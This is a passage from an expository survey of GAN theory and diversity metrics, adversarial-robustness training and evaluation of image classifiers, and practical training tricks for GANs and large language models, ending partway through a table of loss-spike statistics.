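### Can a better discriminator enforce diversity?

*Theoretical limitations of Encoder-Decoder GAN architectures* (2017) proves that GANs like ALI also have near-optimal solutions with a limited number of distinct outputs, although ALI's better result had raised hopes that its design prevented mode collapse. In these solutions, the encoder satisfies the objective by extracting meaningless noise from each image.

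Bai, Ma and Risteski (2018), in *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs*, gave a more positive answer. A discriminator that can detect every difference needs far too much data, while a small general-purpose one fails to detect when a generator's output lacks variety. They therefore designed discriminators that are strong only against a particular family of generators.

Suppose the generator is an invertible network. We can then run it backwards to find the noise that produced any image and compute how probable that image is. Comparing the logarithms of these probabilities is enough to distinguish two such generators, and a network only slightly deeper than the generator can do this. With such discriminators, a small neural net distance guarantees a small Wasserstein distance, so the generator cannot have dropped many modes.

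The number of samples the guarantee needs is polynomial in the number of dimensions, but it grows steeply. In Bai and colleagues' formula, the sampling error is proportional to √(d⁴ log n / n) for n samples in d dimensions. With d = 1,000, n must reach about 30 trillion before this falls below 1, ignoring constant factors. The theorem also assumes that a generator of the same family could have produced the real data, and that training reaches a small distance. Invertible networks spread their output over the whole space, but photographs do not fill that space, so a second theorem covers generators whose output lies on a lower-dimensional surface.

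In experiments with two-dimensional data, Bai and colleagues found that the neural net distance tracked the Wasserstein distance well even with ordinary discriminators. They suspect that mode collapse in practice comes from poor optimisation rather than too little data.

Some restriction on the generator is probably unavoidable. Cryptographers believe that pseudorandom generators can stretch a short random string into a longer one that no efficient test can tell from a truly random string. A generator that stretches 100 random bits into 200 can produce at most one in 2¹⁰⁰ of the possible outputs. *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves that, if suitable pseudorandom generators exist, a simple neural network can fool every discriminator of polynomial size and still be far from the data in Wasserstein distance. This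 holds even with unlimited data, and even if another network could reproduce the data perfectly. Such a failure is much harder to notice than duplicate faces, but the example is artificial, and nobody has shown that ordinary training produces such a generator.

A large discriminator creates a different problem when data are limited. Thanh-Tung and colleagues point out that a sample of real images and a sample of generated ones almost never share an image, even if the two distributions are identical. A large enough discriminator can therefore memorise which images are real, in which case its success is not evidence of the generator's quality. They calculate that a network with one hidden layer and a few million to a few hundred million parameters, about the size of discriminators used in practice, could do this for typical datasets. Such a discriminator becomes extremely steep near individual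 real images, so it can pull many generated images towards the same few. They propose a gradient penalty along the lines between real and generated images. They argue that R1, which penalises the gradient only at real images, helps training converge but does not stop the discriminator from memorising.

### The usual score and what it misses

The birthday test needs a person to look at images, so researchers usually report the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). They pass real and generated images through Inception-v3, an image classifier, and record 2,048 features of each image. They then calculate the means μ and covariances Σ of the features in each set, where the covariances describe how the features vary together. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) gives the formula:

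FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

Here r stands for real, g for generated, and Tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower scores are better. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations.

FID compares only the means and covariances of image features. Suppose a feature is −1 or 1 in real images, with equal probability. A generator that produces 0 half the time, −1.41 a quarter of the time, and 1.41 a quarter of the time has the same mean and standard deviation. Its FID is zero, although it never produces a value found in real images.

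Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026) showed in *The Fault in Our Metrics* that a good score requires little variety. They treated random sets of real ImageNet photographs as if a model had generated them, and compared them with the full training set of 1.2 million. A set of 10,000 had an FID of 4.13, and a set of 50,000 had an FID of 0.85. A generator that had memorised those 50,000 photographs and could produce nothing else would therefore score better than most published models.

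FID also combines realism and diversity in one number. Vashist and colleagues propose measuring them separately. Their fidelity score is the average distance from a generated image to the nearest real one, and their coverage score is the average distance from a real image to the nearest generated one. Lower is better for both.

| Model | FID | Fidelity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN (GAN) | 6.67 | 81.82 | 70.67 |
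| StyleGAN-XL (GAN) | 2.09 | 76.17 | 62.56 |
| DiT-XL/2 (diffusion, 250 steps) | 1.92 | 58.00 | 53.91 |
| JiT-H/16 (diffusion, 99 steps) | 1.65 | 56.58 | 52.65 |
| JiT-H, further trained to lower its FID (one step) | 0.39 | 61.71 | 54.45 |

StyleGAN-XL and DiT-XL/2 have almost the same FID, but StyleGAN-XL covers the real images much less well. The model in the last row has an excellent FID but is worse on both other scores than the slower model above it. The people who proposed the new scores also made these comparisons. The new scores are also flawed, because a generator that copied real photographs would do very well on them.

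An older pair of scores, precision and recall, also separates realism from diversity. Recall is the share of real images that fall within a distance of a generated image set by the spacing of the generated images. Vashist and colleagues found that recall hardly changed when they increased a set of real photographs from 10,000 to 50,000, although the larger set must cover the data better.

The classifier's features are another weakness. Inception-v3 was trained to recognise objects, so its features tend to miss differences in texture and sharpness that people notice. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) cites evidence that FID rates diffusion models' pictures of faces lower than people do. *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (2025), a study with human raters, found that Inception features detected plain mode collapse well but missed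 subtler cases, such as an animal that stays the same while the background changes.

### GAN losses inside diffusion models

In 2025 and 2026, GAN losses have been important for speeding up diffusion models. A diffusion model turns noise into an image in tens or hundreds of small steps. In distillation, engineers use this model as a "teacher" and train a "student" to generate similar images in only one or a few steps, often with help from a discriminator. Methods of this kind include LADD, UFOGen, DMD2 and SiDA.

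Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hybrid Distillation*, combined a GAN loss with score distillation, which compares the teacher's and the student's estimates of the direction in which images become more probable. Their student reached an FID of 1.39 on ImageNet in a single step. The discriminator receives images with added noise. With the GAN loss alone, the FID was 2.43 when they used every noise level from 0 to 1, and 9.98 when they left out levels below 0.3. They explain that heavy noise hides the differences the discriminator needs, while very light noise lets it memorise real images, which leads to mode collapse. They added another loss to manage the trade-off between fidelity and diversity.

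A GAN loss can also help protect diversity. The main loss in DMD2 is computed only on images the student produces, so it gives no signal about kinds of images the student never makes. According to *Data-Forcing Distillation* (2026), the discriminator partly compensates for this by bringing in real data, but it makes training less stable.

Many evaluations of image generators still draw only one image per prompt, so they cannot reveal a lack of variety. *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead draws 256 images per prompt and measures the best result among the first k. On this measure, a model that always succeeds on half the prompts and never on the rest scores 50% for any k, while a model with a 40% chance on every prompt scores 40% with one image but 92% with five.

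They compared five students with their teachers on four benchmarks. Every student was ahead with one image, but as the number of images grew, the teachers overtook four of the students on every benchmark. The fifth, which stayed ahead, had learned to follow its teacher's path from noise to image, without a GAN loss. For three prompts that both models always got right, images from the teacher Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large were on average 2.5 to 3.4 times as far apart as those from its student, in a feature space that reflects their content. In a controlled comparison, DMD2 lost diversity during training, while a path-following method kept it. But DMD2 combines a GAN loss with another loss that favours the most common kinds of image, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the lost diversity is due to the GAN loss.

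*A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* (2026) traces most of the lost diversity to the student's first step. Adding a small component, trained for that step alone, restored much of the diversity without changing the rest of the student.

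## What can be proved about networks trained to resist adversarial examples?

Adversarial training involves only one network, unlike a GAN, and if the worst-case loss is low enough, that network is guaranteed to classify its training inputs correctly under every permitted alteration. But measuring this loss requires finding the most damaging alteration of each input, which can be done exactly for a linear classifier, though generally not for a deep network.

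### When the worst change has a formula

A linear classifier multiplies each input number by a weight, adds the results to get a score, and picks the positive class if the score is above zero. With weights (2, −1) and input (1, 0.5), the score is 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5. Suppose the positive class is correct and an attacker may change each input number by at most 0.1. The most damaging change lowers the first number to 0.9, because its weight is positive, and raises the second to 0.6, because its weight is negative. The score falls to 1.8 − 0.6 = 1.2, so the answer is still correct.

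In general, if the attacker may change each number by at most ε,

worst-case score = score − ε × (sum of the weights' sizes)

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses this formula in one of its proofs. In the example, the weights' sizes add up to 3, so no attack with a limit below 0.5 can change the answer. An engineer can also put the formula into the loss and train on the exact worst case. With the standard logistic loss, the result is still convex in the weights, so training can reach the global minimum.

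The formula also shows why tiny changes to an image can change the score so much. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and the usual limit on the change to each is 8/255, or about 3% of the brightness range. If every weight has size 0.01, the worst change within this limit moves the score by about 0.96. Changes of the same size in random directions mostly cancel and typically move it by only 0.017. A classifier can therefore classify images with random noise correctly and still misclassify adversarial examples.

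### Searching for the worst change in a deep network

In a deep network, the slope of the loss changes as the input moves, so there is no such formula. Mądry and colleagues instead used projected gradient descent, or PGD, which starts from a random point within the permitted limit. At each step, PGD calculates the slope of the loss for every pixel, moves each pixel a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls back any pixel that has passed the limit. After a set number of steps, the training algorithm updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered image. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2 brightness levels each, with a limit of 8 levels out of 255.

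By Danskin's theorem, this weight update lowers the worst-case loss if the loss is continuously differentiable and the search finds the exact worst alteration. Neither condition holds, because the networks use activation functions with sharp corners and the search is only approximate. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on experiments, in which the loss on altered training images fell steadily.

The quality of the search used in training matters a great deal. A network trained with a one-step search and a large limit on the size of the alterations learned to withstand the alterations that search found, but had no resistance to PGD. Network size matters too. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes gave the same answer for every image, although they could learn to classify unaltered images well.

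Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD was missing much worse alterations by running it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The searches ended at many different alterations, but their losses were very similar, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated alterations with higher losses could exist.

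Longer searches for adversarial examples found more failures in networks trained to resist them. The CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 50.0% against the seven-step attack used in training and to 45.8% against a 20-step attack. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 93.2% to 89.3% when the search increased from 40 steps and one starting point to 100 steps and 20 starting points. Because a stronger attack might find more failures, measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on the true figure.

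### How a weak attack can flatter a network

PGD can also fail just because the network's scores are large. Suppose a classifier has two classes and the correct one scores 5 higher than the other. The slope of the standard cross-entropy loss contains the factor 1/(1 + e⁵), or about 0.007. If we multiply all the network's scores by 100, every decision stays the same, but the gap becomes 500 and the factor is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, so the network looks robust even though it is exactly as vulnerable as before.

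Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 network. An attack using cross-entropy left the network's accuracy at 79.7%, close to the 81.3% on unaltered images. Better attacks reduced it to 40.2%. Dividing the network's scores by a constant was enough to make PGD much more effective.

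They proposed a loss that doesn't change when all the scores are multiplied by the same positive number. It is the negative of the correct class's lead over its highest-scoring rival, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. With scores of 10, 6 and 2, where the first is correct, the loss is −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5, and it stays −0.5 if every score is 100 times larger. They also made the step size adjust automatically. It starts at twice the perturbation limit and halves whenever progress stalls, and the search then resumes from the best point so far.

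Their test, AutoAttack, combines four attacks. Two are versions of this improved PGD, one with each loss. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search without gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail.

Croce and Hein tested 49 published deterministic networks. For all but one, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The gap exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks, including eight for which it exceeded 30. One CIFAR-10 network, whose designers had reported 31.4%, scored 89.48% under the attack with cross-entropy and 0% under two of the others. For another network, FAB left accuracy at 79%, the same as on unaltered images, while random search cut it to 20%.

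AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' released CIFAR-10 network only from 47.0% to 44.0%, and that of their MNIST network from 89.6% to 88.5%. Their conjecture about PGD was therefore roughly right for networks trained their way, but PGD was a poor test of many other defences.

AutoAttack also gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, and Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimum test. A lower limit requires a certificate, either from direct analysis of the network or from a method such as randomised smoothing, which combines the network's answers to many noisy copies of an input. Few networks have limits as close as those of one MNIST network in Croce and Hein's study, whose robust accuracy is at most 93.96% according to AutoAttack and at least 93.32% according to a certificate.

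### Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10

AutoAttack remains a popular benchmark, according to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026). The public leaderboard RobustBench uses it to rank networks. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that the leaderboard covered more than 120 defences by 2022 and that it also lists the lowest accuracy any known attack has produced for each network.

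With the usual limit of 8/255, the best CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's 2020 comparison had a robust accuracy of 59.5%. In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74% with a much larger network and many artificially generated training images. An almost invisible change still causes an error on about one image in four.

Robustness also tends to reduce accuracy on ordinary images. Mądry and colleagues' architecture reached 95.2% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images after ordinary training, but 87.3% after adversarial training. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) still treats this trade-off as unsolved. It examines training images that the network classified correctly but that an attack could make it misclassify with alterations limited to a tenth of the usual maximum size. Altering these images less during training hardly affected robust accuracy but could improve accuracy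 on unaltered images. Part of the trade-off may therefore come from altering borderline images too strongly during training.

### Robust overfitting

Engineers usually train ordinary image classifiers for as long as they can, because test error tends to keep falling even after training error reaches zero. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarial training can reduce robustness on test images if it runs too long. They repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment and measured robust error (100% minus robust accuracy) throughout training. Robust error on test images fell to 43.2% soon after the first cut in the learning rate, at 100 passes through the data, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while robust error on the training images kept falling.

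They called this robust overfitting, and found it on every dataset they tried. (SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes.)

| Dataset | Limit per pixel | Lowest robust test error | Robust test error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

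The obvious remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the version of the network that did best during training. TRADES, a method that balances accuracy on altered and unaltered images, had reported a robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which many researchers saw as a substantial advance. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its robust error rose to 50.6%. Plain adversarial training with early stopping reached 42.3% with the same architecture and the same attack. They concluded that early stopping alone could match the gains of virtually all recent improvements to the algorithm, which made much of the progress since 2017 look less impressive. When the released versions of the two methods were later tested with AutoAttack, their robust accuracy was almost the same, at 53.4% for early stopping and 53.1% for TRADES.

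Choosing the version with the lowest test error gives an unfairly low figure, because the test images influence the choice. Rice and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on a smaller network, using 1,000 images held back from the training set to decide when to stop. The test error was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the version that did best on the test set, so stopping early still helped.

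Other standard remedies did no better than early stopping when used alone. When the smaller network was trained to the end, the best setting of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) gave a robust error of 55.2%, masking out random squares of the training images gave 48.8%, and blending pairs of images gave 49.1%. Larger networks had lower robust error but still overfitted. Only extra data clearly improved on early stopping. The error fell to 40.2% when early stopping was combined with 500,000 additional images labelled by an ordinary classifier.

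Nobody has established why robust overfitting happens. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, suggest that the network stops using features that several classes share. Wheels, for example, help distinguish both cars and trucks from animals, but they also raise the score for "truck" when the image shows a car. Once the training loss is low, the network can lower it further by relying less on wheels, even though this makes the network easier to fool on new images.

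Wei and colleagues trained a network for 200 passes through CIFAR-10, and its robust test accuracy peaked at the 108th. Their measure of shared features rose until that point and then fell. Training with soft labels, which give some probability to similar classes, largely prevented both this fall and the overfitting. This fits their explanation, but the loss of shared features could also be a side effect of memorising the training images.

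### Why robust learning can need more data

Schmidt and colleagues had noticed the large gap between training and test performance two years earlier. Their CIFAR-10 network withstood attacks on almost all its training images but on only 47% of its test images, although it classified 87% of unaltered test images correctly. They asked whether the training set might be too small to teach the network to resist attacks, and proved that it can be in a simple model.

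In the model, each input is a list of d numbers. The two classes are centred at θ and −θ, where the numbers in θ are of typical size 1. Each example is its class's centre plus Gaussian noise of size σ in each number. Even when σ grows in proportion to the fourth root of d, a single labelled example is enough to learn a good ordinary classifier, which uses that example as its weights.

Suppose that d = 10,000, σ = 5 and every number in θ is 1 or −1. The score of a new example from the positive class then averages about 10,000 and typically varies by about 2,600, so the classifier is almost always right. But its weights are noisy, and their absolute values add up to about 40,700. By the worst-case formula, an attacker who may change each number by up to 0.25, a twentieth of σ, can reduce the score by about 10,200, which makes the classifier wrong about half the time. If we instead use the average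 of ten labelled examples as the weights, much of the noise cancels, and the attacker can reduce the score by only about 3,800, which is rarely enough to cause an error.

In general, averaging works if the number of examples is at least proportional to ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no learning method can do much better, however much computing power it uses. With fewer than ε²√d / log d examples, up to a constant factor, every method has an expected robust error close to 50%. With so few examples, the best estimate of the class centre is small enough for the attacker to subtract it from every positive example and add it to every negative one. Someone who has seen only the training data then cannot tell the two classes apart.

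For a fixed attack limit, robust learning in this model therefore needs about √d times as much data as ordinary learning, ignoring constants and the logarithm. For images the size of CIFAR-10's, √d is about 55.

The result depends heavily on the type of data. In a second model of the data, every input number is either 1 or −1. A network that first rounds each number to the nearer of these two values undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is again enough. A linear classifier, which cannot round, still needs many more. MNIST digits are almost purely black and white, and a rounding layer greatly reduced the amount of data needed for robust training on MNIST, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. This may be why robust accuracy is so much higher on MNIST.

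Photographs are not Gaussian clouds around two centres, so the theorem does not give the amount of data CIFAR-10 requires. But experiments support its general conclusion that robust accuracy requires more data than ordinary accuracy. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, ordinary accuracy levelled off with far less data than robust accuracy, and Rice and colleagues found that extra images helped.

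### When overfitting is harmless

*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) proves that an adversarially trained network can fit its training data almost perfectly and still resist attacks on new data. In the paper's setup, each input is a set of patches, one of which contains a signal that reveals the class, while the others contain only noise. The network has one attention layer, which weights the patches, and a fixed output layer.

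If the signal is strong enough for the number of training examples, the robust test error is at most

exp(−C × d × SNR² × (1 − τ/‖μ‖)²)

where C is a constant, d is the number of values in a patch, SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, τ is the attack limit and ‖μ‖ is the signal's length. An attack half as long as the signal cuts the exponent to a quarter, so a bound of one error in 10,000 becomes one in 10. Stronger attacks within the theorem's range also stop the attention layer from learning, and the network then acts like a linear classifier. Once the attack is as long as the signal, no classifier can have a robust error below 25%.

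This model is far from the networks in use. The theorem assumes training uses the exact worst alteration, which nobody can compute for an ordinary deep network. With N training examples, the width of the attention layer must grow at least in proportion to N², and d at least in proportion to N² times that width. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, d would have to be around 6 × 10¹⁸, ignoring constant factors, while a whole image contains only 3,072 numbers.

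Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data with at most 22 training examples and on image datasets with added noise. In both, robust accuracy was high only when there were enough examples and the signal was strong enough. The theorem shows that overfitting can be harmless in adversarial training, but Rice and colleagues found that it is usually harmful on standard datasets.

### Stability and early stopping

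Another approach asks how much the trained weights would change if we replaced one training example. If they would hardly change, the network cannot depend much on any single example, so its generalisation gap must be small. Hosseini, Cao and Sayed (2025), in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training*, apply this idea to training spread over several computers that exchange weights with their neighbours. With n examples in total, learning rate η and T steps, they prove that

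generalisation gap ≤ 2AηT × (Bε + A/n)

where A limits how fast the loss changes with the weights, and B limits how fast its gradient changes with the input. The bound grows with both the attack limit and the length of training, which agrees with robust overfitting.

Combining the bound on the gap with a convergence result gives a rule for when to stop training. Longer training reduces the optimisation error roughly in proportion to 1/(ηT), but it raises the bound in proportion to ηT. Ignoring constants, the best compromise is ηT = 1/√(ε + 1/n). With ε = 0.1, 100 examples and a learning rate of 0.03, that means stopping after about 100 steps.

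The theorem requires a convex loss, so it does not cover deep networks. Hosseini and colleagues tested it with logistic regression, a linear method, on ten computers that each held ten examples. The measured gap grew with the attack limit and the length of training, which is consistent with the bound.

Even for linear classifiers, the bound is too loose for large datasets. If A = B = 1, ηT = 30 and ε = 0.1, it is 6.6 with 100 examples and still 6.0 with a million. If the classifier's weights are limited in size, the true gap shrinks to zero as the number of examples grows. The part of the bound that more data cannot reduce therefore comes from the proof rather than from adversarial training itself.

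### The law of robustness

In 2021, Bubeck and Sellke proved a "law of robustness", which gives a minimum size for a network that fits noisy labels with error below the noise level and whose output doesn't change steeply. Under certain assumptions about how the inputs are distributed, such a network needs at least about n × d parameters for n examples with d numbers each. For CIFAR-10 this is about 154 million, while a ResNet18 has about 11 million. The real requirement may be much lower, because photographs vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixels suggests.

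A steep function is easy to attack, so one might expect the law to explain poor robustness on new data. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, try to make this connection. Let s² be the part of the squared error that comes from label noise and that no predictor can avoid on new data. If a function has training loss r without an attack and its steepness is at most L, an attack of length ρ can raise its training loss to at most (√r + Lρ)². Its robust test loss is at least s², so

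robust generalisation gap ≥ s² − (√r + Lρ)²

With s² = 0.25, r = 0.04 and Lρ = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16.

But this inequality does not explain why attacks make generalisation worse, because the gap it guarantees shrinks as the attack gets stronger. In the example, the guaranteed gap would be 0.21 without an attack and zero with Lρ = 0.3. Wei and colleagues, however, found that robust overfitting becomes more severe at higher attack limits, up to 8/255.

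More and colleagues also derive a minimum steepness for functions that fit noisy data. For general data, it grows in proportion to n^(1/d), where n is the number of examples and d is the number of values in each input. For images, it hardly grows at all. With 3,072 values per image, n^(1/d) is 1.004 for 50,000 examples and 1.008 for a million times as many. When they consider only functions with a small robust loss, the minimum also depends on the length of the attack. Their results use squared error and cover all functions of limited steepness, including those that a neural network can't represent or that training wouldn't find. The results don't involve the number of parameters, which is central to Bubeck and Sellke's law, and More and colleagues leave experiments to future work.

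## Which tips and tricks do practitioners use, and where do they come from?

Few theorems so far help an engineer choose a learning rate or rescue a failing training run. Engineers learn how to do these things from experience, colleagues and published training reports. A trick is usually meant to prevent a particular failure, such as a generator that gets almost no gradient or a loss that suddenly jumps.

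### The ganhacks list

Soumith Chintala, Emily Denton, Martin Arjovsky and Michael Mathieu wrote a popular list of GAN tricks, which grew out of a 2016 conference session called "How to Train a GAN?". Practitioners call it ganhacks, after its GitHub address. The copy in Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, has 17 numbered headings and reads like notes between colleagues. One entry is just "optim.Adam rules!", and two headings are labelled "notsure".

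One of the first tricks on the list changes the generator's loss. Let s be the discriminator's raw score for a generated image, which it converts into the probability D = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) that the image is real. The generator can lower either of these losses by raising s:

original loss = log(1 − D), with slope −D
changed loss = −log D, with slope −(1 − D)

Early in training, the discriminator recognises fakes easily. If it gives a fake a 1% chance of being real, the gradient with respect to its raw score has size 0.01 under the original loss and 0.99 under the changed loss. The generator's gradient from that image is proportional to this number, so the changed loss makes it 99 times as large without altering its direction. The two losses give equal gradients when the discriminator's estimate is 50%, and at 99% the sizes are swapped. The changed loss therefore gives the largest gradients for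 fakes that the discriminator detects, rather than for those that already pass as real, as the original loss does.

This is the non-saturating loss that Goodfellow and colleagues suggested in the original GAN paper. Programmers implement it by labeling the fakes "real" when training the generator. But the generator no longer lowers the same quantity that the discriminator raises, so the problem is no longer strictly a min-max problem, and the proof based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence does not cover it.

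Other tricks keep the discriminator from becoming too confident. With ordinary labels (1 for real and 0 for fake), it can keep lowering its loss on images it already classifies correctly by pushing their raw scores ever further from zero. The ganhacks list recommends replacing each real label with a random number between 0.7 and 1.2, and each fake label with one between 0 and 0.3. Because the loss is linear in the label, only the average labels, 0.95 and 0.15, matter in the long run. For an image that is clearly real, the discriminator's best output is then 0.95, which corresponds to a raw score of about 2.9. Occasionally swapping labels has a similar effect. If 5% of real images are labelled fake, the average label for real images is again 0.95. In his 2016 tutorial, however, Goodfellow advised softening only the real labels, because softening the fake ones can encourage the generator to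 keep making the same images.

The advice to put real and generated images in separate batches concerns batch normalisation, which subtracts the batch mean from each unit's values and divides by their standard deviation. Suppose a unit's value averages 1 on real images and 3 on generated ones. In a mixed batch, the normalised values average below zero for real images and above zero for generated ones, so the unit separates them. In separate batches, both averages are zero, and the discriminator has to use some other difference. The list gives no reason for the advice, but one effect is probably that the discriminator finds it harder to tell the two kinds of image apart.

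Adam, the optimiser most favoured in the list, keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient and one of the squared gradient. It divides the first by the square root of the second, so parameters with small gradients move about as far as those with large ones. In *Training GANs the right way*, Beckham (2021) says he has used almost nothing else for GANs and doesn't know why it works so well. He suggests that network designs may have evolved to suit Adam, which would happen if researchers kept the designs that trained well with it and dropped the others.

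The list also includes warning signs. A discriminator loss of zero means failure, and a gradient norm above 100 usually does too. A steadily falling generator loss is also a bad sign, because the generator is probably fooling the discriminator "with garbage". The list advises against trying to balance the two networks with a schedule based on their losses: "It's hard and we've all tried it."

In *Are GANs Truly Distributive Learners?*, a set of MIT lecture notes, Aiylam, Alam and Wang (2018) found no consensus on how often to update the discriminator. Some papers recommended one discriminator update per generator update, some recommended several, and others warned that too good a discriminator leaves the generator without a gradient. One of the two "notsure" headings is about the same question.

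Some of these tricks later gained theoretical support. Mescheder and colleagues, for example, showed that adding noise to the discriminator's inputs, one of the tricks on the list, makes training converge locally. Others became less necessary. Beckham writes that he has not needed any of the listed tricks since adopting spectral normalisation, which divides each of the discriminator's weight matrices by the largest factor by which it can stretch an input. But he mostly trains GANs on images only 32 or 64 pixels wide. The list now opens with a note that nobody maintains it and that it may not have been relevant even in 2020.

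### Warm-up and clipping in language models

Practitioners use a different set of tricks for large language models, and public information about them is patchy. According to Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), published reports show only what worked and leave out the loss spikes and late-night debugging. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, is much more open. It describes the training of six language models with between 0.9 billion and 375 billion parameters, and counts their failures.

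Learning-rate warm-up means starting with a tiny learning rate and raising it gradually. For the 375-billion-parameter model, the rate rose over 4,500 steps from one ten-thousandth of its peak to its peak of 0.00014. The other five models warmed up over 3,000 steps. When the engineers changed the data mixture midway through the largest run, they discarded Adam's running averages and warmed up again over 1,000 steps.

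Warm-up prevents instability at the start, when Adam's averages are based on only a few batches and the loss may curve steeply. The stability threshold 2/η from edge-of-stability theory suggests why it helps. For plain gradient descent, making the learning rate η 10,000 times smaller means training can stay stable at 10,000 times the curvature, which gives it time to reach a region where the loss curves less steeply. The theory does not provide a duration for warm-up, and Google's troubleshooting guide *How can optimization failures be debugged and mitigated?* gives no typical value either. Some models need only 100 steps, while others, particularly transformers (the networks behind most language models), may need more than 40,000.

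Gradient clipping limits the damage from an unusually large gradient. If the gradient's length exceeds a limit, usually 1, clipping shrinks it to that limit and keeps its direction, so a gradient of length 5 is multiplied by 0.2. Adam already cancels any constant change of scale, because doubling every gradient doubles both the numerator and the denominator of its update. Clipping therefore matters mainly for outliers. In the largest *K2-Horizon* run, clipping took effect on about 1.5% of steps in the first phase and 0.5% in the second.

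Gradient clipping does not always stabilize training. Google recommends it for sudden gradient spikes but notes that a longer warm-up sometimes fixes instabilities that clipping cannot. Marin, an open project that builds language models, had loss spikes while training a model with 32 billion parameters. Its engineers tried a tighter clipping limit, skipped steps with outlying losses or gradients, and clipped the updates, but none of these changes helped much.

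### Keeping scores from growing

Training can also become unstable because of attention, the operation that lets a language model combine information from different tokens. An attention layer computes a list of numbers called a query for the current token and a list called a key for each token it may use. Multiplying the query by each key gives each token a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. With two tokens and scores of 2 and 1, the weights are about 73% and 27%. If the queries and keys both grow tenfold, the scores become 200 and 100, and the second weight falls to about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The layer then uses only one token, and almost no gradient is left to correct this.

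The usual remedy, QK-norm, rescales every query and key to a standard size before multiplying them. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) used it in all their runs for *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* to study a similar problem in the model's last layer, which gives each possible next token a score called a logit. During long training runs, the logits can all drift away from zero together.

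In exact arithmetic this drift would be harmless, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. But engineers save time and memory by training with 16-bit numbers, which are imprecise. Logits of 0 and 0.5 make the second token about 1.65 times as likely as the first. If both logits grow by 300, the common 16-bit format rounds them both to 300, which makes the two tokens equally likely.

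Chen and colleagues attribute the drift to Adam. The gradients for the different tokens add up to zero, but they generally no longer do once Adam divides each by its own typical size. For example, gradients of −0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, divided by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, become −1, 3 and 2, which add up to 4. In a small model trained at a deliberately high learning rate, the run with the least precise arithmetic failed first, a mixed-precision run failed later, and a run with a 32-bit last layer stayed stable. Switching only the last layer to plain gradient descent with momentum also prevented the failure.

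Engineers had been using a remedy for logit growth, called z-loss, long before this explanation. It adds a small penalty to the loss when the logits move away from zero, and it came from the training of PaLM, Google's 2022 language model. Chen and colleagues found that z-loss and the other remedies they examined all control rounding error, although their inventors had designed them for different reasons.

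### After a loss spike

None of these precautions prevents every loss spike, so engineers also have routines for handling them. The oldest is to resume training from an earlier saved copy of the model, called a checkpoint. *COPUS* (2026) reports that the PaLM team met about 20 spikes in its largest model. Each time, the team went back about 100 steps and skipped the batches of data that had triggered the spike. Meta's OPT team lowered the learning rate before restarting. For *K2-V2* (2025), the predecessor of K2-Horizon, engineers left narrow spikes alone and went back to a checkpoint only after wide ones.

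*K2-Horizon* reports unusually complete figures on loss spikes and rollbacks. It counts a spike when the loss rises above its recent median by more than five times its typical fluctuation, and a rollback when training rewinds by more than 250 steps, the interval between checkpoints.

| Model | Steps | Spikes in the final run | Spikes in discarded training | Rollbacks | Deepest rollback (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
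| 0.9 billion | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 3 | 6,005 |
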